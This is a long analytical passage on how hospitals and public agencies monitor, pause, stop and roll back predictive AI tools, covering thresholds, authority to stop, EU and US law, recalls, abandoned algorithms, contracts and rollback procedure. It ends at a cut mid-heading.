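A good tool changes the outcomes that its deployer uses to judge it. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, of whom 30 would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat the flagged patients and prevent half of those 30 cases, so the hospital observes only 15. The tool's positive predictive value then appears to be 15% instead of 30%. If another 10 patients deteriorate without a warning, the tool has identified 30 of 40 cases (75%), but the hospital counts only 15 of 25 (60%).

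*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* gives the example of a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. If the drugs work, the patient stays uninfected and the prediction looks wrong. This bias grows as the tool gets better at improving outcomes.

Preventing deterioration can also trigger a false alarm on a control chart. Suppose the hospital set its baseline during silent running, when 30% of flagged patients deteriorated. With 100 alerts a week, the lower limit would be about 16%. Once staff began acting on the warnings, that share would fall to about 15%, and the chart would raise an alarm about a tool that was preventing 15 cases a week. The baseline for a live tool should therefore come from live use. Even then, an apparent improvement can mean that care has worsened. If tired staff stopped responding to the warnings, more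 patients would deteriorate and the share would climb back towards 30%.

Good measured performance can also hide harm. A model may predict that certain patients will do badly, and doctors may respond by withholding a treatment that would have helped them. The patients then do badly, and the model looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that such cases are possible, and warns that removing a beneficial tool because its measured performance fell would harm patients. It also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. Roughly, if a model predicts that 30% of a group will deteriorate and 30% still do after doctors begin acting on the prediction, their actions have not helped.

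The size of the problem depends on the tool. A conversation about end-of-life care probably prevents few deaths, so deaths remain a fairly good test of Penn's model. Sepsis predictions are much harder to check, because treatment can prevent sepsis and because an alert can prompt the antibiotic orders that some hospitals use to count cases.

Hiding a tool's output for randomly selected patients can test its influence on staff. It can also reveal the tool's accuracy, because the hidden output prompts no treatment for those patients. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* discusses this method and the ethical objection that, once clinicians rely on the tool as part of standard care, patients without it may face greater risk or receive less attention.

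Hiding warnings can do considerable harm. If the hospital in the example hid 10 of its 100 weekly warnings, an average of three of those ten patients would deteriorate, compared with 1.5 if staff had seen the warnings, or about 78 extra cases a year. The 520 warnings hidden over that year would let the hospital estimate the tool's accuracy to within about four percentage points.

This would be hard to justify for a tool known to work that well. But a hospital is often unsure whether its tool helps at all, particularly after a major update. A short randomised comparison then seems as defensible as a trial of a new treatment. The hospital could limit the risk by hiding only warnings just above the threshold, where missing one should matter least, but it would then learn about the tool's accuracy only for those patients.

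Another remedy is to track patients' outcomes instead of the tool's accuracy. The hospital cares most about outcomes, but too many things besides the tool affect them. Davis and colleagues compared actual readmissions at Vanderbilt with the number a model predicted, and saw a possible decline in the ratio over the last year of their data. Better care could explain this, but so could a model that had begun to overestimate risk.

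*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* uses causal inference to try to estimate what would have happened without the treatment that the tool prompted. The simplest form compares treated patients with similar untreated ones. This doesn't require withholding the tool's warnings from anyone, but the records must show why doctors treated one patient and not another. The analysis may miss reasons that weren't recorded, such as a patient looking grey and frightened.

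Many hospitals would probably do better to start with a simpler check, in which a clinician who has seen neither the score nor the outcome reviews a sample of charts and judges whether a warning would have been reasonable at the time. This takes staff time and reviewers will sometimes disagree, but successful treatment will not make the tool look worse.

### Weighing a pause under uncertainty

A deployer usually has to decide whether to pause a tool before it knows whether the tool is faulty. Let p be the probability of a fault, B the harm that a sound tool prevents each week, and H the harm that a faulty one causes. Leaving the tool on has an expected benefit of (1 − p) × B and an expected harm of p × H. The deployer should pause when the expected harm is greater, which means when:

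p > B ÷ (B + H)

Suppose a week with a faulty tool does four times as much harm as a week without a sound one, so B is 1 and H is 4. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. The deployer should pause the tool if the probability that it is faulty is above 20%, even if it is more likely than not to be sound.

This can lead to a different decision from a control chart. The result from the week when 12 of 100 warnings were correct is about ten times as likely if the true positive predictive value has fallen to 12% as if it is still 20%. If the hospital previously put the chance of such a fault at 2%, it should now raise that estimate to about 16% and leave the tool on. But if a recent software update had already raised the estimate to 5%, the chance is now about one in three, and the hospital should pause the tool even though the result is above the chart's 8% limit and has raised no alarm. This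 calculation somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence because it assumes that a fault would lower the value to exactly 12%.

The formula omits the disruption caused by pausing a tool. If the confusion and extra work total S and the pause lasts T weeks, the threshold becomes (B + S/T) ÷ (B + H). With S at 2, the threshold rises from 20% to 30% for a four-week pause and to 60% for a one-week pause. A short pause requires stronger suspicion because its benefits have less time to make up for the disruption.

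H also has to be measured against having no tool, since even a weakened tool may be worth keeping. Penn's model still flagged 42% of the patients who died in the later period. If doctors would have forgotten to have most of those conversations without a prompt, pausing the model would have made things worse. Pausing it could have helped if doctors had come to read a missing prompt as a sign that no conversation was needed. Parikh and colleagues measured the model's performance, so we can't tell from their study which was the case.

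The formula also leaves out degrees of fault, the option of restricting a tool to certain wards or patients, and the question of who is harmed. A fault confined to one group of patients may hardly affect the total. Davis and colleagues ask whether a change in one group should be enough to pause a tool, but don't answer. In most cases B and H are guesses. Making people state their guesses is still useful, because two managers who disagree about a pause may find that they agree about the evidence and disagree only about how bad a fault would be.

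### Thresholds for warning, stopping and restarting

Staff can't be expected to estimate these probabilities during a night shift, so the deployer needs to set simple limits in advance. Crossing a warning threshold starts an investigation while the tool keeps running, and crossing a stop threshold triggers a pause. In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) recommend both thresholds for pathology laboratories and argue that each laboratory should set its own numbers. They acknowledge that their framework is an expert proposal that nobody has formally validated.

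Mayo Clinic used a simpler system, with four colours to show clinicians Control Tower's status. Blue meant normal operation, and green meant a minor change, such as a new screen layout. Yellow meant that performance might have declined, for instance because the scores were a day old, and clinicians could use the tool at their discretion. Red meant a serious error, such as an input that was missing altogether, and staff were told not to use the tool until the team had fixed it. The red criterion is particularly good because the team can check it in minutes without any outcome data. Yellow is less helpful because a busy doctor can't do much with a warning that a score may be wrong.

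The following table shows limits a hospital might set for a sepsis alert that fires 100 times a week and usually has a positive predictive value of 20% in live use. The limits for outcomes come from the control-chart example, and the others are invented.

| Monitoring | Warning threshold | Stop threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | An important input is missing twice as often as usual | An important input is missing for every patient |
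| Outputs | The number of alerts changes by 30% in a week without a known cause | No new scores for four hours |
| User behaviour | Three similar complaints in a week | A confirmed report of scores in the wrong patients' charts |
| Outcomes | Positive predictive value below 12% in one week | Below 8% in one week, or below 14% over four weeks |

If a tool stops producing scores, the hospital still needs to announce a pause so that nurses don't mistake missing warnings for low risk.

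Large deployers also have to avoid stopping a tool over trivial changes. With 40,000 alerts, the three-standard-error limit in this example would be 19.4%, so a fall from 20% to 19% would cross it. Davis and colleagues note more generally that a statistically significant decline may not matter clinically. They describe how much inaccuracy is acceptable as an open research question. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, also calls for more guidance on how to monitor these tools.

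The deployer should find the cause of the fault, repair it and test the repaired tool in silent running before restarting it. Yousef and colleagues similarly call for laboratories to revalidate a tool before reactivating it if a change warrants revalidation, and to retrain it only after investigating the cause. An unexplained recovery is weak grounds for a restart because the fault may come back.

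The hospital should compare results from silent running with those from an earlier silent period, because treatment prompted by the tool affects only live results. If 30% of warnings were correct in silence before launch and 15% in live use, a repaired tool that reaches 20% in silence has not recovered, even though 20% is higher than the live figure. The test also has to run long enough to collect enough warnings. With 400 silent warnings, the hospital could reliably distinguish 30% from 20%, but not from 28%.

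The standard for restarting should be clearly higher than the one for stopping. If a tool stops below 14% and restarts at 15%, chance variation could switch it on and off repeatedly. The deployer should also set a date for deciding whether to restart or retire the tool, so that a pause doesn't become permanent by neglect.

### How many hospitals monitor their tools

In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed a government-funded survey from 2024 and found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI through their electronic health record. Of these, 79% reported some evaluation or monitoring after implementation, but only 58% did it for all or most of their models.

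Another 18% answered "don't know", which leaves about 3% who said they did no monitoring. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the tools, the hospital probably has no routine that would reliably stop a faulty one. The figures may also be too favourable, because hospitals reported on themselves and only 51% responded.

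"Monitoring" is a broad term, and Mayo's team could truthfully have said it was monitoring even though it collected no outcome data. Evaluation with local data is a more demanding standard. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes a study in which 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Scientific American quotes Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, as saying he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.

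The work can take a lot of staff time. According to the same article, Stanford Health Care needed 115 hours over eight to ten months to audit two models for fairness and reliability. Mayo's routine checks took five to ten minutes twice a week, or perhaps 9 to 17 hours a year for one model. The shorter checks can find a broken data feed, but they can't show whether a model's predictions are still correct.

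Chang and colleagues found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to check accuracy and bias locally. They also tend to have fewer alerts, so even a well-designed control chart would take longer to detect a fault there. A stop threshold based on missing inputs or scores is probably more realistic for these hospitals than one based on outcomes.

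## Who has the authority and the duty to stop a tool

A stop threshold protects patients only if somebody on duty has permission to act on it. Suppose a hospital's sepsis alert stops receiving new scores at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. The nurse in charge notices that no warning has appeared for hours, but she cannot switch the alert off. The technician on call can, but doesn't know whether that would be safe. The committee that approved the alert next meets in three weeks. Each of them could reasonably leave the decision to one of the others.

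### Who may pause a tool, and who may remove it

Many hospitals have not settled who can stop an AI tool and who must. Kim, Boag and colleagues (2023), in *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 89 professionals about how health systems adopt AI, 70 of them from a partnership made up mostly of large US health systems. Participants reported that nobody was clearly responsible for looking after a tool once it was live, and many had never decommissioned one. One person in an operational role said, "It is really hard to decommission things." The interviews ended in January 2023, so practice may have improved since, but these organisations had joined a project on AI governance and were probably better prepared than most.

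One clinician suggested that three parties share responsibility for each tool: the clinician who owns it, the developer or supplier, and a statistician who checks that it is still accurate. That arrangement suits a decision about permanent removal, because each party knows something the others don't, but the hospital would struggle to reach all three if it needed to stop a tool on a Sunday night.

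It therefore makes sense to separate the authority to pause a tool in an emergency from the authority to remove it permanently. A pause has to be quick, and the hospital can undo it the next day if the alarm was false, so a more junior person can order one with less proof. Permanent removal is much harder to undo and can wait for evidence. Participants in the interviews made a similar distinction. They found decisions to decommission very difficult, but thought a serious safety problem called for urgent removal even with little notice. Delay can affect many patients. Michigan's first sepsis model flagged about 22 hospitalisations a day, so it would have flagged about 460 during a three-week wait for a committee.

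A hospital might divide the authority like this:

| Who | May do alone | Must tell |
|---|---|---|
| Any user | Disregard the output for one patient and report a fault | The shift supervisor |
| The supervisor on duty | Pause the tool throughout the hospital | Staff who use it, the technician on call and the tool's clinical owner |
| The clinical owner, with technical and statistical staff | Restrict the tool, roll it back, or restart it after testing | The governance committee and the supplier |
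| The governance committee | Retire the tool | Every department that uses it, the supplier and, where the law requires it, a regulator |

The staff who use the tool must be told first, including those who see its output indirectly, such as a pharmacist whose worklist depends on its score. The supplier must also be told, because the tool may have the same fault at other hospitals.

A supervisor's authority to stop a tool is of little use if she needs a technician who isn't available. One technical specialist told Kim and colleagues that round-the-clock support was key but expensive and hard to build. A small hospital could instead give the supervisor a simple control that hides the score and displays a notice that the tool is off, and technicians could finish the shutdown in the morning.

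Anyone who wants to stop a tool has to find out who owns it. Interviewees said that a clinical leader with a connection to a supplier could sometimes start a purchase without a central review. One expert on regulation thought most health systems that "click the box" to turn on a new feature of their record software never put it through a governance process. Nobody can then say who approved the feature or who should decide whether to keep it. A list of every tool in use, naming each one's owner and explaining how to switch it off, would solve much of this problem.

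### What discourages people from stopping a tool

Even people with clear authority to stop a tool may hesitate because of the money already spent on it. Suppose a hospital paid $400,000 to install a tool that costs $100,000 a year to run and saves $60,000 a year. The $400,000 is gone whatever the hospital does, and keeping the tool loses another $40,000 every year. But stopping it means admitting that the purchase was a mistake, so a manager may keep it and hope the next version is better.

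At John Muir Health in California, some AI pilots had poor uptake or fell short of projections, and costs were a concern. The chief medical information officer told Becker's Hospital Review that the organisation kept them because the suppliers were still improving them in response to feedback. This may be the right decision for a young product, but the same reason would justify keeping any tool whose supplier responds to feedback, so the hospital should also set a date by which the results must improve.

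A tool is easier to stop before anyone depends on it. FMOL Health in Louisiana ended its contract for a billing tool before launch, after installation proved far more complex than the supplier had described. Baptist Health South Florida dropped an online guide that directed patients to the right kind of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and in 90% of cases it recommended urgent or emergency care when more suitable options were available. These are executives' own accounts, and neither tool was an alert that clinicians relied on, so they show little about how a hospital would remove one.

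Stopping a tool is harder when it brings in money or reduces what the organisation pays out. A benefits agency that has cut its budget to match an algorithm's expected savings must find that money again if it stops using the algorithm. The department that gains from the savings may also have authority over the tool, which is a good reason to give somebody else the power to pause it.

Fear of liability can push a hospital to keep a tool running or to switch it off. The hospital may worry that if it switches off a sepsis alert, the family of the next patient treated late will blame that decision. But if it leaves a faulty alert on after a written complaint, the complaint becomes evidence against it. A record of why the supervisor paused the tool and what staff did instead should help the hospital defend switching it off. Kim and colleagues found that legal uncertainty also made health systems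 more reluctant to tell one another and suppliers how they use and govern AI. One hospital may therefore learn of a fault long before its neighbour does.

Finally, a deployer may have no good alternative to its supplier. City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, stopped using commercial AI for clinical documentation because of security and privacy concerns and built its own replacement, which few hospitals can do. Mahaska Health, a one-hospital system in Iowa, dropped separate pilots partly because Epic's planned products were likely to duplicate them. This simplifies its systems, but a hospital that gets its AI and its patient records system from the same company will find it harder to stop using either.

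### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these choices legal duties for tools it classes as high-risk. It divides the duties between the supplier, which the Act calls the provider, and the deployer.

Suppliers must make it possible to stop a tool. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires them to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. "As appropriate and proportionate", overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a particular output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The Act leaves the safe state to be defined for each system. For a sepsis alert, it should arguably include an on-screen notice that the tool is off. Suppliers may build these measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out, so a hospital cannot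 assume that its tool will arrive with a working stop button.

The deployer must decide who will exercise the authority to stop a tool. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that names a nurse as overseer but requires her to get a director's permission before every pause would have trouble meeting that standard. The EU AI Act otherwise leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, and it does not expressly require an overseer to be on duty at night.

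The duty to stop is in the fifth paragraph of Article 26. It applies when a deployer has reason to consider that using the system according to its instructions may present a risk. The deployer must then do two things:

- inform the supplier or distributor, and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for such products), without undue delay
- suspend use of the system.

"Reason to consider" and "may" set a low standard of proof, so a hospital does not have to establish a fault before the duty begins. The Act uses "risk" in the narrower sense of EU product law, which is a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended use. An alert with many false warnings would not automatically qualify. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the supplier, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

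"Without undue delay" applies to the notice, and the paragraph gives no separate deadline for the suspension. Still, a hospital would find it hard to justify using a tool for days after reporting a risk. The text also has no exception for a faulty tool that is still better than having no tool. Under this rule, Penn could have kept using its mortality model during the pandemic only by arguing that the remaining risk was acceptable.

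Deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for a model like Penn's, which predicts death within 180 days, because the hospital would be free to delete the predictions at about the time it learned the last outcomes.

The European Commission's *Article 20* places a separate duty on the supplier, which must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system, as appropriate, if it has reason to consider the system in breach of the Act. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk, the supplier must investigate the causes, together with the deployer that reported it, and inform the authorities. A nurse's complaint at one hospital could therefore lead to a correction at every other hospital that uses the tool. Neither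 duty covers a tool that is safe and lawful but useless, so the deployer has to retire such a tool on its own initiative.

### When the European duties begin

None of these duties applied in October 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include decisions about public benefits, pricing of health insurance and triage of emergency patients
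- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, listed in Annex I.

The original date for the Annex III uses was 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three articles. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council say that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected.

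Medical devices belong to the later group. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that they remain in the high-risk regime, whereas AI in machinery has left it. However, the amending law lets the Commission limit particular requirements where a product's own safety law protects people equally well. A separate proposal, explained in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, would keep medical AI within the Act but exempt it from the high-risk requirements unless the Commission later reinstated some of them. If lawmakers adopt it, the duty to suspend may apply to a benefits agency in 2027 but never to a hospital's sepsis alert.

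### Duties in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of Article 26. A hospital's duties depend largely on whether its tool counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Kim and colleagues note that many algorithms that support clinical decisions or prioritize patients for a specialist service may fall outside the agency's authority.

For devices, most of the responsibility lies with the manufacturer. When a manufacturer corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health, federal rules require it to report this to the FDA within ten working days. If the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it can order the manufacturer to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals to stop using it. The FDA seldom needs to do this because companies usually start recalls themselves.

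Hospitals have a duty to report suspected harm from a device, but no duty to stop using it. They must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer about any death the device may have caused or contributed to, and must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. Accreditation, professional standards and the threat of a lawsuit may still lead a hospital to stop using the device, but the supervisor on duty has no clear instruction to do so.

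The FDA can also approve some changes to an AI device in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their likely effects and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This helps suppliers repair drift quickly, but a hospital may receive several versions of a device under one authorisation, and a plan does not by itself give the hospital a right to refuse one. The law allows the FDA to require that a plan include notification if the device does not function as intended under the plan, which could give a hospital an early reason to pause its use.

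Federal agencies have a more direct duty to stop a tool. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires them to discontinue any "high-impact" AI tool that does not comply with a set of minimum practices. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had one year to put them in place.

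An agency can avoid this duty in two ways. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency could also argue that its tool is advisory and not a principal basis for decisions. UnitedHealth makes a similar argument about nH Predict, and the test would be just as hard to apply to a federal benefits office. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it covers the veterans' hospitals but not private hospitals or state governments.

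Other well-known American guidance is voluntary. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, calls for procedures to decommission AI systems safely (Govern 1.7). It also calls for mechanisms, with assigned responsibilities, to disengage or deactivate a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use (Manage 2.4). This is close to the division of authority in the table above.

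The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued guidance on responsible AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance recommends formal governance, monitoring after launch and confidential reporting of safety events. Hospitals do not need to follow it to keep their accreditation, though an accreditor's advice probably influences a hospital board more than a technical framework does.

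*Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* (Zahid, Sharma and Ahmed, 2026) includes decommissioning in one of the four capabilities it recommends for public health agencies. Nearly all of the nine experts asked to rate the framework considered each capability relevant. Their ratings show that specialists think agencies should be able to shut a tool down, but don't show that any agency can do so.

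### Recalls of AI medical devices

Recall records give a rough idea of how often suppliers act. A research letter in JAMA Health Forum, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

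The most common reason for recall was a diagnostic or measurement error, with 109 recalls (60%). Another 44 (24%) involved a delay or loss of function. These two groups call for different responses from a hospital because staff are likely to notice a device that stops working, but a device that gives a wrong measurement can still appear to work normally.

The early timing of the recalls suggests that ordinary use reveals faults that testing before authorisation missed. A hospital should therefore watch a new device most closely in its first year, when its staff also have the least experience with it. But recent devices have had less time to accumulate late recalls, so the true share of early recalls is probably somewhat lower than 43%.

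The FDA counts a correction as a recall even if the device never leaves the hospital, and a software update can qualify, so hospitals did not necessarily stop using a device in each of the 182 recalls. The count also includes faults in the equipment around the AI, and it leaves out software that the FDA doesn't regulate as a device. With a 6% recall rate, the other 94% may work well, or they may have faults that nobody has looked hard enough to find.

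### What happens when nobody inside acts

If neither the deployer nor the supplier stops a harmful tool, people outside those organisations have to make them stop it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 algorithms that critics wanted organisations to abandon, in fields such as policing, hiring, education, benefits and health care. Some used machine learning and others used hand-written rules. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 by the time of the study.

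The researchers built a timeline of each case from news reports, court documents and other public material, and sorted the events into six phases:

1. Discovery: outsiders learn that the algorithm exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for more than a year before a report made it public.
2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home-care nurses to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect 1,200 patients.
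3. Dissemination: the criticism reaches a wider audience. Oregon's human services department decided to drop a child-welfare tool about two weeks after an Associated Press investigation, although its work on the tool had gone on for four years.
4. Dialogue: the organisation responds. When a user reported harmful advice from the US National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot, an executive publicly accused her of lying, then withdrew the accusation.
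5. Decision: the organisation keeps, repairs or abandons the algorithm, or a court, regulator or legislature decides for it. The study classes Epic's overhaul of its sepsis model as a repair.
6. Death: the organisation moves to another process, and the people affected seek redress for past harm.

The phases can repeat, overlap or be absent, so they are more useful for describing a dispute than for predicting its outcome.

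Owners chose to stop using most of the abandoned algorithms. Forcing them to stop through courts or regulators took much longer, often years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home-care benefits, and their lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to reach a settlement. New laws banning a particular use took less time than lawsuits under existing laws.

Johnson and colleagues report that consumer products were abandoned sooner than tools that organisations use on people who may not know about them. A chatbot's users can see its mistakes and post them online, whereas a patient is unlikely to know that she had a sepsis score. They add that stand-alone products were easier to abandon than algorithms that other procedures depended on. Early public notice, access for independent testers and media coverage all helped critics. Complaints that organisations settled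 privately were less likely to lead to repair or abandonment.

These findings are discouraging for hospitals. A clinical alert runs inside other systems, patients rarely see it, and outsiders can't test it without patient records. Hospitals therefore lack almost all the conditions that speed abandonment, and they depend more on their own staff to stop a tool than the public cases might suggest.

The study's figure of 24 out of 40 does not show how often campaigns succeed, because the researchers chose cases with enough public documentation to reconstruct and counted an algorithm as abandoned if even one of its users had dropped it. The finding about media coverage may also be skewed, since many cases came from databases of publicly reported incidents and tools that organisations withdrew quietly had little chance of inclusion. The two orderly retirements that the University of Wisconsin's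 committee recorded would probably not have qualified.

Public sources are weak evidence of motives too. Few organisations explained their decisions, and those that did often cited harm. Johnson and colleagues suspect that pressure from shareholders and financial forecasts also played a part, but only interviews with the decision-makers could establish this.

When one organisation stops using a tool, people elsewhere may not be protected. PredPol, a predictive policing company, lost contracts with some US cities but kept dozens of others. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its product, the company changed its name to Geolitica. Another company acquired some of its technology in 2023 and still maintains versions of it. Similarly, if a hospital drops a faulty tool without telling other customers, they may keep using it.

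### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

The Arkansas case shows that a tool can be hard to stop when the agency running it can't explain it. The state's Medicaid programme pays for helpers who visit disabled people at home. Nurses used to assess how many hours of help each person needed. In 2016 the state began using RUGs, a rule-based algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment and assigned hours to each group.

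Many people lost hours although their condition had not improved. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, a cut of more than three hours a day. Johnson and colleagues recount that one beneficiary wrote to the state asking it to turn the algorithm off and go back to assessment by people. Nobody at the state could explain why that person's hours had fallen.

A nurse who did the assessment could tell that 32 hours was not enough, but she no longer decided the number. The officials who could have suspended the algorithm resisted doing so. They had adopted it to make decisions fairer and more consistent than individual judgement, which was a reasonable aim, since two nurses might well have given the same person different hours. But consistency did not help people to whom the formula always gave too few hours, and the state had left its front-line staff no way to correct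 the result.

Legal aid lawyers sued the state, and in 2018 a judge invalidated the algorithm, largely because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. The court didn't need to decide how many hours anyone should have. A procedural flaw is often easier to prove than a bad prediction, because the evidence is in the agency's own files. It is also easier for the agency to fix, by giving proper notice of the next algorithm.

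The state abandoned RUGs about three years after introducing it. Officials then rushed to create another way to allocate care, which included training people to carry out assessments. They had fought for years to keep the algorithm without preparing for a loss in court. If the court had ordered the state to stop within a day, the state might have had no sound basis for setting anyone's hours.

The state later paid three plaintiffs a $460,000 settlement, and the algorithm's developer, interRAI, paid none of it. Johnson and colleagues see this as a general weakness in the law, because a supplier that bears no cost has little reason to correct a product that other agencies still use. The argument is fair, but not every fault is the supplier's, since Arkansas chose to tie the groups to hours and chose how to announce the change. A contract or law that divides the cost would have to distinguish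 between a faulty product and a harmful use of a sound one.

### Cancelled public systems

A larger collection of cases suggests that agencies stop tools on their own more often than the Arkansas dispute implies. *Automating Public Services* (2022), from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, examines 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled, in areas such as benefit fraud, child welfare and policing.

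In the Data Justice Lab's study of cancelled systems, agencies' own doubts about whether a system worked were the most common factor, and played a part in about half the cases. Protest, critical reporting and legal action also contributed, often in combination. Johnson and colleagues' cases give more prominence to outside critics, mainly because their study looked for campaigns rather than cancellations. A system that an agency dropped because it didn't save money would fit only the Data Justice Lab's study.

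Together, the two findings suggest that an agency is readier to stop a tool that fails at its purpose than one that achieves a harmful purpose. An agency loses money by keeping a fraud detector that finds no fraud, but when a care algorithm cuts spending as intended, the people it harms have to make the agency see a problem. Internal reviewers who check only whether a tool meets its targets would catch the failed fraud detector and approve the care algorithm. They therefore need to hear from the people the tool affects, or at least from the staff who deal with them.

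Neither study could measure what share of harmful systems stays in use, because both started from cases that had become public. The Data Justice Lab's collection also leaves out systems that agencies kept, so it can't show which factors make cancellation more likely. Doubts about effectiveness, for example, may be just as common in agencies that kept their systems.

### Contract terms that make stopping possible

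A deployer can lose its authority to stop a tool through its contract with the supplier. The supplier may control the servers, own the logs and charge the full fee during a pause. The deployer should negotiate these terms before signing, while it can still choose another supplier.

- Right to suspend. The deployer should be able to stop the tool immediately, on its own judgement and without proving a fault. The contract should say who makes the technical change if the supplier hosts the software, and how quickly, including at night. Fees should fall during a pause for a suspected fault. A hospital that pays $20,000 a month whether or not the tool runs has already paid for the next month's warnings, and its managers will feel some pressure to use them.
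- Access to logs. The deployer needs the inputs, the output, the software version, the threshold and the time of each result, in a format its own analysts can read. It should receive copies regularly, because a supplier in a dispute may be slow to provide them. The EU's duty to keep logs covers only those under the deployer's control, so a hospital whose supplier holds all the logs could comply with the law and still be unable to trace a fault.
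- Notice of changes. The supplier should announce new versions, changed inputs and altered default thresholds early enough for the deployer to test them, perhaps 30 days ahead, with a shorter period for urgent repairs. The deployer should be able to postpone an update or return to the earlier version. The supplier should also pass on faults that other customers have found.
- Help on exit. The supplier should disconnect its data feeds, return or delete the deployer's data, and provide records that the deployer needs to review old decisions. The contract should fix the price of this work in advance, because a deployer that has decided to leave has little bargaining power.

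Arkansas's experience suggests adding a contract term on who pays if a software fault leads to compensation or a large review of past cases. Suppliers will resist unlimited liability, and a small one might not survive it. A cap may be more realistic, or an agreement that the supplier pays for faults in its software and the deployer pays for errors in its own settings.

Many deployers will struggle to get these terms. Kim and colleagues found that suppliers often lacked, or would not share, the information that hospitals needed to check a product before buying it. A supplier that refuses to show how its model performed is unlikely to hand over every log afterwards. Large health systems can insist on the terms or build their own tools. Small hospitals already use group purchasing organisations, which negotiate with device manufacturers for many buyers at once. The hospitals could ask these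 organisations to negotiate a right to suspend a tool as well as its price.

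## Returning to an earlier version or to none

An organisation that stops an AI tool can return to an earlier version or work without the tool. Returning is harder than it sounds because the earlier version worked with a particular alert threshold, data feed and screen display, and the organisation has probably changed some of these since. Removing the tool avoids that problem, but other systems may still depend on its scores.

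### The steps of a rollback

Suppose a hospital updates its sepsis alert on a Monday, and by Wednesday complaints and missing data suggest that the new version is faulty. A careful rollback would go like this:

1. Stop new outputs. The hospital blocks new warnings, hides the score and displays a notice that the alert is off. The model can keep running in the background, since its scores may help engineers find the fault.
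2. Deal with outputs in progress. Some nurses will have opened a warning without answering it, and some doctors will have received a message without yet seeing the patient. A clinician should assess these patients without the score. If a nurse's answer silences later warnings for some hours, as it does in San Diego, engineers also have to clear those silences. Otherwise the restored version may give no warning about patients whom the faulty version flagged.
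3. Restore the whole earlier set together. The set includes the model, its alert threshold, its display and its data mapping, which is the table that tells the software where in the patient's record to find each input. A tool built on a language model also needs its old prompts, the written instructions that accompany each request.
4. Test. Engineers run archived cases through the restored version and compare the results with its original scores. If a patient's record once scored 22 and now scores 19, some part of the set is different. A language model can give varying answers to the same request, so testers have to judge whether its answers are equivalent. The restored version should then score live patients silently for long enough to show a normal number of alerts.
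5. Reopen. The hospital turns warnings back on, perhaps on one ward first, and tells staff which version they are using and how it differs from Monday's.
6. Watch. The monitoring limits have to suit the restored version. A control chart with a baseline from the other version could raise alarms about a tool that is working, or miss a real fault.

The data mapping needs particular care because the hospital's records keep changing. If Mayo Clinic restored a mapping made before it linked the new code for troponin tests, for example, the old fault would return. Engineers therefore have to restore the old mapping and reapply any later repairs. If they can't find one of the parts, the hospital should leave the alert off until they do.

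### An old model with a new threshold

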